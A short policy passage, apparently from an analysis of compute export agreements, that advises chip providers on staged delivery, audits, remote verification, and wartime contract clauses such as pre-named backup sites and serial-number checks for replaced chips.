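Staged delivery and audits matter most, and each depends on the other. If the fighting makes new chips twice as valuable to the government, the ceilings also double, provided the provider is still willing to withhold the chips. The provider should also arrange checks that don't require a visit, such as location signals and records from companies that rent the chips.

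War can also cause unintended breaches. CNAS reports that Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the Emirates, and that local rules on keeping data in the country had limited backups abroad. A government in that position might move its chips to a safer site and so break the clause on named buildings. It could also sell chips and report them as destroyed. The contract should therefore name backup sites in advance and require serial numbers and physical remains before the provider replaces a lost chip.

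If the provider could accept the targeting ban failing in wartime, it can write a wartime exception to the ban and keep enforcing the limits on location and customers. Otherwise, it should host the service outside the country or not make the deal.
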